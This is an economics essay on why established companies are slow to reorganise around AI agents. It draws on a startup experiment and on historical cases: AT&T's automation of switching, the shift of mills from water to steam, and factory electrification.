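Adopting agents alone lowers profit from 100 to 95, because the insurer pays for them while the queues remain. Reorganising alone lowers it to 90, because without agents nobody has time to check the claims that supervisors used to approve. Agents therefore reduce profit by 5 in the old organisation but raise it by 40, to 130, in the new one. The difference, 45, measures how strongly the two changes complement each other. Reorganisation gives the same difference, since it reduces profit by 10 without agents and raises it by 35 with them.

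A careful manager who tests one change at a time will try agents, see profit fall and cancel them. If she then tries simpler approvals on their own, profit will fall again. Both results are accurate, but she never tries the two changes together, which is the combination that works. Like Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper, she has to go down before she can climb higher. The founders of a new insurer have no old organisation to protect, so they can start in the best of the four boxes, at 130, provided they know which one it is.

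A search for the highest profit using ordinary calculus follows small improvements, so it can get stuck in the same way. Milgrom and Roberts used a method that works even when profit does not change smoothly or has several peaks.

Complementarity does not always trap a company. If agents alone earned 105, the two changes would still be complementary, but the manager would keep the agents and later reorganise for another 25. The trap exists only where every first step loses money, and better agents could remove it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues show in a model that a marginal improvement in AI can trigger an abrupt reorganisation of work. If better agents raised the earnings from making both changes from 99 to 101, the best choice would jump from changing nothing to making both changes. Some companies that look stuck today may therefore be right to wait.

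An established company can also make both changes at once. If the disruption cost the insurer 60, the extra 30 a year would repay it in two years. But real reorganisations involve many more than two decisions. Ten yes-or-no changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, so a manager willing to make many changes at once still has to work out which combination to choose.

### The experiment with 515 startups

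Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, call this search for where and how AI creates value in a company's work the "mapping problem". They tested whether teaching would help founders solve it, using 515 startups on the AI Founder Sprint, a three-month online course run by the business school INSEAD. The median startup had a team of four (Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*). Just over half had launched a product, just over half had customers and about a third had revenue (Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*).

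The researchers had registered their plan in September 2025 as *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*. A computer sorted the startups by continent, progress so far and how much they already used AI, then assigned them at random to two groups. The sorting made the groups alike on all three.

Both groups received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, attended three-hour technical classes every week and could pitch to investors. They differed in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. In one group, 260 startups studied general entrepreneurship, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test an idea cheaply. The other 255 studied how particular companies had rebuilt their work around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after.

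One case was FazeShift, which automates the collection of unpaid invoices. The usual process has eight steps, and clerks copy information by hand between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. In FazeShift's version, AI runs the whole process and people handle only the exceptions it flags. Another was Ryz Labs, whose founder gives the same product description to several AI coding tools and tests the resulting versions with users, where a conventional team would spend months building one. A third, Ranger, first sold software testing as a manual service. Once its founder knew which steps were routine, he automated them, which delayed his need for investors.

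The table compares the startups that studied these cases with those that took the general workshops.

| Outcome | Case-study startups compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
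| Demand for labour | No change |

The case-study startups' extra uses of AI were mostly in product development and strategy. Buteau reports that both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages. The case-study startups' extra tasks were internal, such as building products and financial models, and they did no more customer interviews or investor pitches than the rest. The figures for capital imply that founders in the general workshops wanted to raise about $557,000 on average, compared with about $337,000 for those in the case-study workshops.

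In *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a startup that built a chain of AI steps to sort documents, check them against regulations and price bids. The startup hired no technical staff, and during the programme it went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers.

Most startups probably gained much less than the average suggests, because the largest revenue gains came at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose 90 startups earn $1,000 each and ten earn $10,000 each. If only the ten improve, to $27,000 each, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its previous level, though the other 90 gain nothing. The actual gains were less concentrated, since Buteau reports some benefit at all levels. It was also hard to predict which startups would gain most. *The Mapping Problem*, a Thinking Aides blog post written with help from AI, reports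 that startups that were ahead when the course began did not gain more than the others, and neither did those with technical founders.

### Know-how or access?

Both groups had the same tools and the same technical classes, so know-how about where to use AI can explain the difference, but access to AI cannot. Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional use raised revenue by about 26%. This restates the main result, because 26% compounded over 2.7 extra uses comes to roughly 1.9 times. The estimate assumes that the workshops helped only through the uses that the researchers counted. If founders learned something else from the cases, such as how to price a service, the figure per use is too high.

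The experiment contained no non-AI firms, and the startups in the general workshops had found six uses for AI on average. No one recorded whether these startups were after the same customers as the other group. The experiment therefore did not test the conclusion Clark (2026) draws from it in *Import AI 452*, that AI firms will out-compete non-AI firms.

The short teaching time even counts against Clark's conclusion. The registered plan allowed less than six weeks for the workshops, at an hour a week. If that is enough to nearly double average revenue, know-how is scarce but easy to pass on, and laggards can acquire it from a course, a consultant or a former employee of a rival. The experiment is good evidence that many companies don't know how to use what they have bought, but it gives little reason to think they won't learn.

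The results also have some common weaknesses. Revenue was a secondary outcome in the registered plan. One of the three primary outcomes was whether each startup would still be operating six months after the course, but the paper came out in March 2026, too early to know. Founders reported their own progress, and one group had spent weeks hearing about uses of AI, which may have led them to exaggerate their own. Two reviewers checked each reported use and removed duplicates, which should have limited any exaggeration. The study counted finished tasks but did not measure their quality. Thinking Aides gives the example of a startup that replaced its part-time designer with AI and had no person checking the designs.

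The experiment's biggest limit is that it studied startups. A team of four can reorganise over a weekend because it has no supervisor whose approvals must be abolished and no department that stands to lose its work. The experiment shows that founders can learn to find the box worth 130, but an established insurer has to get there from 100 with its existing staff, customers and computer systems. Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, also warns against treating the results as a forecast for established businesses.

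A trial in Kenya also suggests that access to AI does not help every business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, researchers gave some small-business owners an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4, but could not show that it raised revenue or profit on average. In EO's *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money*, Koning, who also worked on this study, says that owners who were already struggling lost about 10%, while those who were doing well gained. He thinks today's better models would produce the same result.

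Yet access to AI can be enough if the supplier has already worked out where to use it. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built ready-to-use AI into the software its sellers already used to run their shops. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest sellers gained the most in proportion. These estimates come from comparing adopters with similar non-adopters, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Sellers on one platform also do much the same work with the same software, so one design suits thousands of them. A home insurer with thirty-year-old computer systems is harder to supply. Still, late adopters can buy the new way of working along with the tool in any industry where a vendor can package the two together.

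### Which companies adopt AI

Management practices predict which established companies take up AI. Coyle and colleagues used a British survey that scores each firm on 23 questions about how it solves problems, tracks performance, sets targets, and promotes and trains staff. They compared firms' scores in 2020 with their use of AI in 2023, allowing for size, industry, age, region and productivity. Firms that scored 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, were about 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to use AI. Among the firms that either used AI or thought it applicable but had not tried it, about 32% used it.

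Firms that were good at setting targets, or that let people below head office make decisions about products, were more likely to adopt AI. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses*, report no link between good management and the use of robotics or specialised software. One possible reason is that a robot is built for a specific job, whereas managers have to work out what to use a general-purpose AI system for.

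The management scores date from three years before the AI use, so AI cannot have caused the good management. But an unmeasured factor, such as an unusually able owner, could have caused both. The survey also recorded only adoption, so a well-managed firm that uses AI without changing any of its work counts as a success.

Experience with one reorganisation may make the next easier. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied American companies that the pandemic had pushed into remote work. Some had to offer more remote jobs than others because they were competing for staff with employers who offered them. Schubert used that pressure to separate the effect of remote work from the effect of being a modern company. Where remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 was 10 percentage points higher, the share of job adverts that mentioned generative AI over the next two years was 0.4 percentage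 points higher. The difference was 0.7 points when he compared occupations within the same company. These effects look small partly because few adverts mentioned generative AI in those years.

Remote work had led companies to invest in shared data, cloud systems and security, and to hire more technical and managerial staff, all of which also helped when generative AI arrived. Schubert suggests that when one change prepares companies for the next, the gaps between leaders and laggards could become lasting. But remote work's effect on AI adoption was much larger in companies that later ordered staff back to the office. He takes those orders as a sign that remote work had gone badly there, so some companies may have turned to AI to fix a failed reorganisation.

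Money also matters. Chatterji and colleagues found that the public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger than the rest and spent more on overheads, which include training, marketing and management. Economists often treat part of this spending as investment in intangible assets such as skills and procedures. Within the companies that bought the product, early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, so the people who know best what the tool can do often have no authority to change the processes it is used in.

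Intangible assets may also grow with use. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI to "organization capital", meaning durable, firm-specific knowledge that staff acquire by doing the work. This is better evidence than the startup experiment that early adopters could keep their lead, because rivals cannot buy such knowledge along with the agent.

Some of the variation depends on who runs the company. A study of 199 founders by Innessa Colaiacovo and Koning, which Buteau summarises in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, found that willingness to hand over work mattered as much to AI adoption as beliefs about what AI could do. An owner who dislikes delegating could hold back a good company, but only until someone else takes over.

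### Knowledge built into the structure

In 1990 the management researchers Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark asked why leading companies often fail at innovations that look minor. They focused on cases where the parts of a product stay much the same but fit together differently, which they called architectural innovation. A company divides its departments according to the parts of its current product, and its staff learn whom to consult and which problems to ignore. This knowledge of how the parts fit together is rarely written down, because nobody needs to think about it. When the arrangement changes, staff keep consulting the same people and ignoring the same problems.

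Their evidence came from makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. By 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for machines in which the pattern touches the wafer. It then offered an option that held the pattern slightly above the wafer, which made the mechanism for setting the gap far more important. Kasper treated the option as a small modification, and customers seldom used it. When Canon succeeded with a machine that also held the pattern above the wafer, Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

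The insurer's departments are likewise organised around the steps of the old claims process. If it asks each department to evaluate agents, the call centre will test how well they take notes, and the accounts department will test how well they send payments. Both may honestly report that the benefit is small. No department has the job of asking whether claims need to pass between departments.

### Tasks that depend on one another

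Speeding up one step of a process is worth little if the next step can't handle the extra work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed the introduction of AI coding tools at 718 companies, using records of 300 million work events such as code changes and calendar entries. Agents made programmers more productive, but the companies' software output rose by less because other programmers had to review the new code. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent a larger share of the changes back for revision.

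Quality can suffer in the same way. The economist Michael Kremer described production in which the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step ruins the rest. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* explains that he named the idea after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If staff carry out each of the insurer's six steps correctly 95% of the time, about 74% of claims go through without a mistake. Suppose agents raise five of the steps to 99%, but the sixth falls to 75% because one overworked supervisor now has to approve everything. Only 71% of claims then go through without a mistake, even though five of the six steps have improved.

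Giving AI neighbouring steps together avoids some of these problems. Demirer and colleagues report in a separate paper that people are more likely to give a step to AI when AI already does the step next to it. Handing over neighbouring steps is harder to arrange in a company that spreads them over several departments.

Anthropic's interviews with customers fit this account. *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that they covered nearly 300 uses of AI at 58 American companies, and that the uses that paid off were mostly those that made someone change how the work was organised. Tools that fitted into existing work without such changes mostly did not pay off. Anthropic has an interest in the findings, and interviews with current customers leave out companies that gave up.

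Some companies understand what they would have to change but hold back because of the legal risk. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that banks worry about hackers and about having to pay if an agent buys something the customer did not want. A bank with millions of customers has more to lose from such a mistake than a startup does, so it may be sensible to move slowly. Existing assets can also hold companies back, as they did mill owners who had already paid for dams and waterwheels. Companies that go ahead may do worse at first, as older American factories did when they adopted AI.

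### Why AT&T took so long

The telephone company AT&T had an almost ideal opportunity to automate. Operators, who connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard, once made up more than half of its workforce. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, but AT&T did not begin replacing its operators until 1919, and it closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied why AT&T took so long to automate the work of its telephone operators. That work was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Operators recorded calls for billing and passed calls between exchanges. To do without them, AT&T had to supply telephones with dials, teach customers to use them, and change its numbers so that a machine could follow them. It also needed equipment to connect automatic exchanges to manual ones, because it could not convert a whole city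 overnight. Serious automation began only once AT&T had adapted the machines and the company to each other.

Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in large markets at first. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million, so connecting calls by hand became much harder as cities grew. In small towns, a few operators could manage for decades more. By 1940 AT&T had converted over half of its network, starting mainly with the big cities, and it converted the rest as equipment became cheaper and towns grew.

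AI agents should spread faster than that, because a company can rent them by the month and does not have to build exchanges. AT&T also had little competition pushing it to hurry for most of the period. It did have rivals in the early years, and some of these independent telephone companies installed automatic exchanges in the 1890s, more than twenty years before AT&T. They had the better technology for connecting calls, but AT&T had the long-distance lines and remained the largest telephone company in the country.

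## When steam replaced water power, did mills switch or were they replaced?

AT&T had little competition during most of the decades it spent replacing its operators. Flour and lumber mills in nineteenth-century America had plenty, but they were also slow to adopt a better machine. Most water mills closed without ever switching to steam. Steam arrived with newer mills, although many of those still used water power.

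Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) traced the change in *Gaining Steam* using handwritten forms from the US Census of Manufactures of 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. They collected about 80,000 records of mills in 689 counties, with each mill's name, yearly revenue and power source. They then matched names from one census to the next to see which mills had survived and which had changed their power source.

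Mills make a good test because millers sold to people nearby, since flour and cut lumber spoiled easily and cost a lot to transport. A county typically had about ten mills in each industry. A steam engine turned the same machinery as a waterwheel, so steam and water mills made the same goods for the same customers.

Steam was not better for every mill. An engine needed fuel and a trained engineer all day, however little the mill produced, but it let a miller expand without depending on the local stream. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam cut the cost of producing each extra unit by about 9% but nearly tripled yearly fixed costs.

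### New mills and old ones

In 1860, 29% of the mills that had opened since the previous census used steam, compared with 8% of the surviving water mills. By 1880 the shares were 47% and 12%. In both years, new mills were about four times as likely to use steam. The table shows the split between new and older mills in each census.

| Share of all mills | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in the past decade, using steam | 23% | 28% | 37% |
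| Opened in the past decade, using water | 56% | 58% | 41% |
| Older mill, already on steam | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Older mill, switched from water to steam | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Older mill, still on water | 18% | 11% | 14% |

Only about 5% of the steam mills in 1880 had switched from water power. But new water mills still outnumbered new steam mills that year, and 55% of all mills ran on water.

Only 2% of the mills of 1880 had existed in 1850. This figure overstates how many mills disappeared, because Hornbeck and colleagues counted a mill as new if it passed to entirely different owners. Some of those owners might have kept a working waterwheel, which would lower the measured rate of steam use among new mills, so the true gap in steam use between new and old mills may be wider.

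Steam mills closed more often than water mills between 1850 and 1880. About 14% of the steam mills of 1850 were still open in 1860, compared with 21% of the water mills. Steam mills were larger on average, which usually helps a mill survive, but they had higher fixed costs to cover every year.

Water mills that switched to steam ended the decade with about twice the revenue of similar mills that did not. Some of that difference probably arose because millers whose trade was growing had the most reason to buy an engine. The Luckenbach brothers of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, outgrew the creek that drove their mill, but installed engines only in 1877, after a fire destroyed the building. An owner rebuilding after a fire faced the same choice as a newcomer, because the old investment was gone. Other mills switched when a son took over from his father.

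To separate the effect of old waterwheels from other causes, the researchers compared counties by their waterpower potential, which depends on river flow and how far the water falls. They adjusted for terrain, transport and access to coal. Counties with one standard deviation less potential had 65% fewer water mills in 1850, so fewer millers there had a wheel to give up. During the 1850s, the share of mills using steam rose 6.8 percentage points more in those counties, and the number of mills grew about 22% more. More new mills opened there, and more existing ones closed.

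Population also grew faster in those counties. Per head, the differences in milling growth are roughly half as large, and most are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence that weak streams hastened the move to steam is stronger than the evidence that they made milling grow.

### Why a miller would keep the wheel

The researchers estimate that in 1850 a steam engine cost about $583 to install and water power cost about $433, including the dam and channels. Steam therefore cost a new mill $150 more than water. A miller who already had a water wheel had to pay the full $583 plus about $34 in other costs of changing over, a total of $617. The difference between $617 and $150 is $467, or about two months' revenue for a typical mill. This is the switching cost, meaning what an established company loses or pays by moving to the new technology.

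About 93% of that cost was money already spent on water power. The researchers assumed that a miller could recover none of it, which is reasonable for a dam built to serve one mill.

Their estimates give a rough idea of how long an engine took to pay for itself. Suppose a water mill sells $6,000 of flour a year and keeps $1,000 after paying for grain and labour. With steam it could charge less, sell about 56% more and keep $1,560. But the engine's fixed running costs are $488 a year higher, so the gain is only $72 a year. A newcomer would recover the extra $150 cost of choosing steam in about two years. A miller who already had a water wheel would need more than eight years to recover the $617 cost of switching, and only about one water mill in five was still open after ten years.

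Both millers would be right, although they have the same trade and information. The miller with the wheel is experiencing lock-in, which means he keeps a technology he would not choose if he were starting afresh. A mill selling $2,500 a year should use water whether or not it already has a wheel, because the engine's running costs would exceed the gain. A mill selling $10,000 a year should buy an engine in either case, because it would gain about $445 a year.

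In the model, the arrival of steam reduced the value of mills already open in 1830, as a group, by less than 0.01%. Competition from steam lowered the value of their future profits by 0.82%, but the option to close or switch to steam offset nearly all of that loss. Steam also spread so slowly that it had little effect on them.

Being able to switch to steam for free would hardly have helped these mills, because it would also have attracted more competitors. Most of the benefit of steam went to customers, through lower prices and more output. The model assumes that new millers enter until the average newcomer earns no more than the cost of starting, so it cannot be used to test whether early users of steam were unusually profitable.

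### Recurring lock-in

Hornbeck and colleagues describe a "recurring lock-in" to water power that did not end when the first generation of companies closed. A miller opening in 1855 with a small trade would choose water because it was cheaper to install and much cheaper to run, and this could be the right choice even if he knew that engines were improving. By 1865 his trade might have grown enough for a newcomer in his position to buy an engine, but he already had a wheel and would keep it. When he closed, another small miller could open with water power and repeat the cycle.

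In 1850, about a third of the mills that would have chosen steam if starting afresh still used water because of switching costs. That share fell as steam spread, but in the model it settles at about a sixth, because some mills always choose water while small and then grow.

The study also simulated how fast steam would have spread under different switching costs. Steam would have reached 30% of mills by 1854 if switching had been free, but not until 1877 if it had been impossible. The actual path was roughly halfway between the two.

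Replacing old companies was therefore not enough to spread steam. Turnover was very fast for an industry, with about four in five mills disappearing from the records every decade. But a water mill's closure helped steam spread only if the next miller chose steam, and small newcomers had good reason not to. Hannan and Freeman's idea that populations of organisations change as new ones replace old ones describes the steam mills well, but it leaves out newcomers who start with the old technology.

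A one-time buyout of old water equipment would not have ended the cycle either. In another simulation, a buyout costing 1% of the mills' yearly output in 1850 immediately doubles the share of mills using steam, but the share falls back to its original path within 15 years.

The buyout still produces a net gain worth about 11% of a year's output, because steam becomes more productive as more mills nearby use it, probably through shared local expertise. Without that effect, the buyout would have cost more than it was worth, and the millers who kept their water wheels would not have been holding back the economy as a whole.

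### If the new technology were cheap to start with

Steam spread slowly because of the combination of high switching costs and an older technology that cost less up front. Hornbeck and colleagues tested this with two hypothetical technologies, each of which would eventually be used by half of all mills. One resembled steam, with a high installation cost and a low cost per unit produced. The other was cheap to install but cost more per unit. They introduced each technology into an industry that already used the other, with the same barriers to switching.

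| Technology already in use | New technology | Years until 47% of mills used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to install | Expensive to install | 16 |
| Identical to the new one | Identical to the old one | 3 |
| Expensive to install | Cheap to install | 1 |

When the new technology is cheap to install, small newcomers choose it from the start, so they have no investment in the old one to abandon as they grow. Incumbents may be just as reluctant to switch, but new companies no longer get locked into the old technology.

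The one-year result is fast partly because new mills could open easily and win customers from old ones. In the payroll town, where clients dread changing provider, even a cheap new technology would spread more slowly if it depended on new firms to bring it in.

### Which kind of technology are AI agents?

Hornbeck and colleagues count large language models, the technology behind AI agents, among the innovations that small firms can use without a large investment. Small sellers on the Chinese e-commerce platform, for example, got AI as part of software they already used.

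The cost of agents also tends to build up with use, as with the cheap-to-install technology in the simulation. A KPMG survey (2026) found that only 26% of organisations could see in real time what their AI systems cost to run. This suggests companies can start using agents without knowing the eventual bill, though it doesn't show that the bill is high.

Agents may resemble steam power in that the subscription may be the smallest part of the cost. The home insurer has to redesign its claims process once, whether it handles 1,000 claims a year or 100,000, so a large insurer can spread the expense over more claims. In a Deloitte survey of business leaders, 67% said that integrating agents was too costly and complex, and only 15% had coordinated groups of agents working at scale. Deloitte sells advice on such projects, so it benefits if they look difficult.

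AI use also rises with company size, as steam use did. Chatterji and colleagues think larger companies may be better placed to fit AI into their work, which could widen the gaps between companies even if they can all buy the same models.

The steam estimates are a poor guide to the size of this obstacle. Mill work stayed much the same after a switch, so the costs of changing over, apart from the lost waterwheel, were only 1.4% of a year's sales. An insurer adopting AI agents may lose little by cancelling old software but a great deal by reorganising its staff. Factories faced the same difficulty when they moved from steam and water to electric power.

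Some old investments make a new technology cheaper to adopt. Schubert models the cost of generative AI as depending on the gap between the digital capabilities it requires and those a company can reuse. Suppose AI requires 100 units of capability and two companies each have 60. If one can reuse all 60 and the other only 30, their gaps are 40 and 70. Companies with more technical staff can reuse more. Unlike a waterwheel, which was worth nothing to a miller who bought a steam engine, good data systems keep their value when a company adopts agents. An insurer with modern systems could therefore have an advantage over a newcomer, while one with thirty-year-old systems might have little to reuse.

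Lock-in recurs when the old technology is the cheapest way for a small newcomer to start, as water power often was for a miller in 1855. A new insurer copying the old claims process would have to hire clerks, handlers and a supervisor before it had many customers, so AI agents will usually be cheaper. Some newcomers may not know how to use them, but the startup experiment suggests that a short course can help.

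Agents look more like the technology that was cheap to install than like steam, so newcomers will probably not keep returning to the old way of working. Established companies may still hesitate for the same reason as millers who already had a water wheel, and they could survive for a long time. A new insurer needs a licence, enough capital to pay claims and customers willing to leave their current company, whereas a new miller needed a building, a source of power and farmers nearby.

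## What happened to factories that electrified early, late or never?

Electric motors, unlike steam engines, let factory owners rearrange the whole factory. At first most owners changed only the source of power, but most of the gains seem to have come from rearranging.

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

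### Three ways to drive a machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reconstructs the electrification of factories from what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these "line shafts" to shorter shafts and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Every shaft turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use, and if one broke, all the machines in the room stopped. Turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

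The first factories to use motors kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the floors above.

In the 1890s some owners began to use group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. Owners could stop one group while the others ran, and could put machines that did related jobs in the same room. Group drive also allowed new building layouts. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been hard to power with belts from a single shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power was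 only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so this saved less than 1% of total cost.

With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Owners could place machines in the order the work required, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Cranes could use the clear space overhead, more light reached the floor, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. The drawback was the cost of the motors. Each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive.

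In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from owners who had raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, because people who speak at engineering meetings tend to be enthusiasts. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

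Unit drive spread slowly, partly because toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and needed years to redesign them. Small factories also had to wait for a utility that could sell them cheap electricity. Engineers were still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

### Paul David's explanation of the delay

Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". An unsigned online summary, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, lists his reasons.

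Owners had little reason to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco and transport equipment, and elsewhere only as old buildings wore out. Few architects and engineers knew how to design an electric factory, and they learned one site at a time. Rivals could copy any better design, so builders had less reason to invest in learning.

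Adding motors to an old factory could lower its measured productivity. Suppose a factory with $100,000 of buildings and equipment spends $10,000 on motors, keeps its steam engine as a spare and produces 3% more. Its output per dollar of capital falls by about 6%. This is one way to get a J-curve, in which measured productivity falls before it rises.

Figures that Devine reproduces only partly fit this account. Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose 52% in ten years. But nearly half of the fall came before 1889, when factories had hardly any electric motors, so duplicated equipment cannot explain all of it.

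David later developed the argument with another economic historian, Gavin Wright. Their *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) argues that the main gains came from the new plants of the 1920s. These plants could have a single storey, because nobody had to stack floors around a line shaft, and lighter walls, because the walls did not have to support the shafts. Their machines could stand in order from raw material to finished product. Old plants usually added motors alongside their existing equipment, and that equipment limited what the motors could do.

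Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright, borrowing a comparison from the economist Arnold Harberger, think this growth worked like yeast, raising everything together, rather than like mushrooms, which come up in scattered places. A few brilliant companies are therefore unlikely to have caused the speed-up, but we can't tell from industry totals whether old factories improved or better ones replaced them.

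Other changes besides electricity also contributed to the acceleration in the 1920s. Hourly wages in industry, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, mainly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Employers also became choosier about whom they hired. David estimated that about half of the acceleration was linked to electric motors.

His argument is about plants, not companies. A company with an old steam-powered factory could build an electric one across town, move its staff and close the first. The statistics would show one plant closing and another opening, although the same company ran both. So even if new plants produced most of the gains, established companies might have owned many of them.

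### Cotton mills in North Carolina

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) tracks individual cotton mills in North Carolina through the shift to electricity. It uses 5,426 records of 714 mills, taken from the state labour department's yearly reports, which listed each factory's workers, power sources and, from 1912, output. In 1905, 5% of the mills used electricity and 82% steam. By 1926, 83% used electricity and 17% steam.

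Electrified mills had 12% higher total factor productivity than the others, but better-run mills may have been more likely to buy motors. Damron therefore compared how each mill changed when it electrified with how mills that did not electrify changed over the same years. Relative to those mills, output per worker rose by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%, about three quarters of the original gap. This method controls for lasting differences between mills, but not for changes that coincided with electrification, such as the arrival of a new manager.

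Electrified mills used about 13% more horsepower and 7% more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain, because total factor productivity already accounts for such inputs. The mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. The reports do not describe factory layouts, but Damron concludes by elimination that the mills must have arranged their machines better.

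The table compares mills that ran entirely on electricity, and mills that combined it with steam or water, with mills that had none.

| Compared with mills without electricity | Output per worker | Total factor productivity | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | 11% higher | 11% higher | 40% higher |
| Electricity with steam or water | 1% higher | 3% higher | 90% higher |

The two small productivity differences for partly electrified mills are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These mills were the largest and had paid for motors, but they were barely more productive than mills without them. The home insurer that gives everyone an agent but keeps all its queues would be in a similar position. The evidence on partly electrified mills is weaker than the 9% and 10% figures because it compares different mills instead of following the same mill over time.

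Steam-powered mills were about 8 percentage points more likely than water-powered ones to electrify by the next report. Water cost almost nothing to use once a mill had its dam, so electricity saved a water mill less. Its owner had a sensible reason to wait, as late adopters of steam had. Larger mills also electrified sooner, probably because they could spread the fixed cost over more cloth.

A mill's prior productivity did not predict when it would electrify, which counts against the idea that good management decided which mills went first. Buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise, by contrast, were already strong companies. Capital and location mattered more for electrification. In other industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity. In 1915 factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use it than those with a single owner,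 but the gap was 3 points among factories in the same industry with the same capital.

New mills adopted electricity earlier than old ones. After 1915 the great majority of new mills started with it, and only 19 of the 136 that opened after 1919 did not. Three of those 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

Outside the cotton industry, new factories also seem to have gained more than converted ones, as David and Wright would expect. Electrified factories produced about 48% more per worker than others with similar size, capital, power and shares of women workers. Among 1,140 factories that Damron could trace from 1915 to 1920, output per worker rose by only about 25% in those that electrified. He thinks the difference arises because established factories were hard to redesign. Some of it could also come from better companies choosing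 electricity, which would raise the 48% figure but not the 25% one.

The cotton mills' gains were small compared with the national rise in productivity. Manufacturing's total factor productivity rose by 76% in the 1920s, while the share of its power that came from electricity rose by 25 percentage points. If every factory that switched had gained 9%, as the mills did, switching would have raised manufacturing productivity by only about 2%. Cotton mills in one state may not represent the whole country, but the gap is so large that most of the growth must have come from redesigned plants, continued improvement in plants that already had motors, or causes other than electricity.

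### Were the gains really slow?

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute the forty-year delay. They used census totals for each industry in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry cheap electricity far, so counties within about 70 km of a hydroelectric plant had an advantage. Industries that already used a lot of power before electrification, such as iron and steel or flour milling, stood to gain most. The researchers therefore asked whether these industries pulled further ahead of the rest in counties near the plants than elsewhere.

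Power-intensive industries gained from being near a hydroelectric plant, and the effect was visible by 1900. By 1920, being near a plant had added about 10% to the productivity growth of an industry at the 75th percentile of power use, compared with one at the 25th percentile. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the power-intensive industries near the plants also had more capital and a wider range of occupations, which suggests that factories had begun to reorganise.

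The benefits of electrification depended on firm size. Productivity, output and employment all rose where an industry's firms in a county had been small, but where they had been large, productivity rose and employment did not. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less pressure to pass on their savings, so they widened their profit margins instead of selling more, as German manufacturers have done more recently.

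Much of the disagreement with David disappears when the same researchers compare industries across the whole country, ignoring location, because they too find long delays. Gains came quickly where cheap power was available, but for years few places had it. This evidence makes learning a less convincing explanation of the delay. Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe's 2007 model attributes the delay to the time factories need to learn a new technology, but factories near hydroelectric plants would have had to learn as well, and they gained within a decade.

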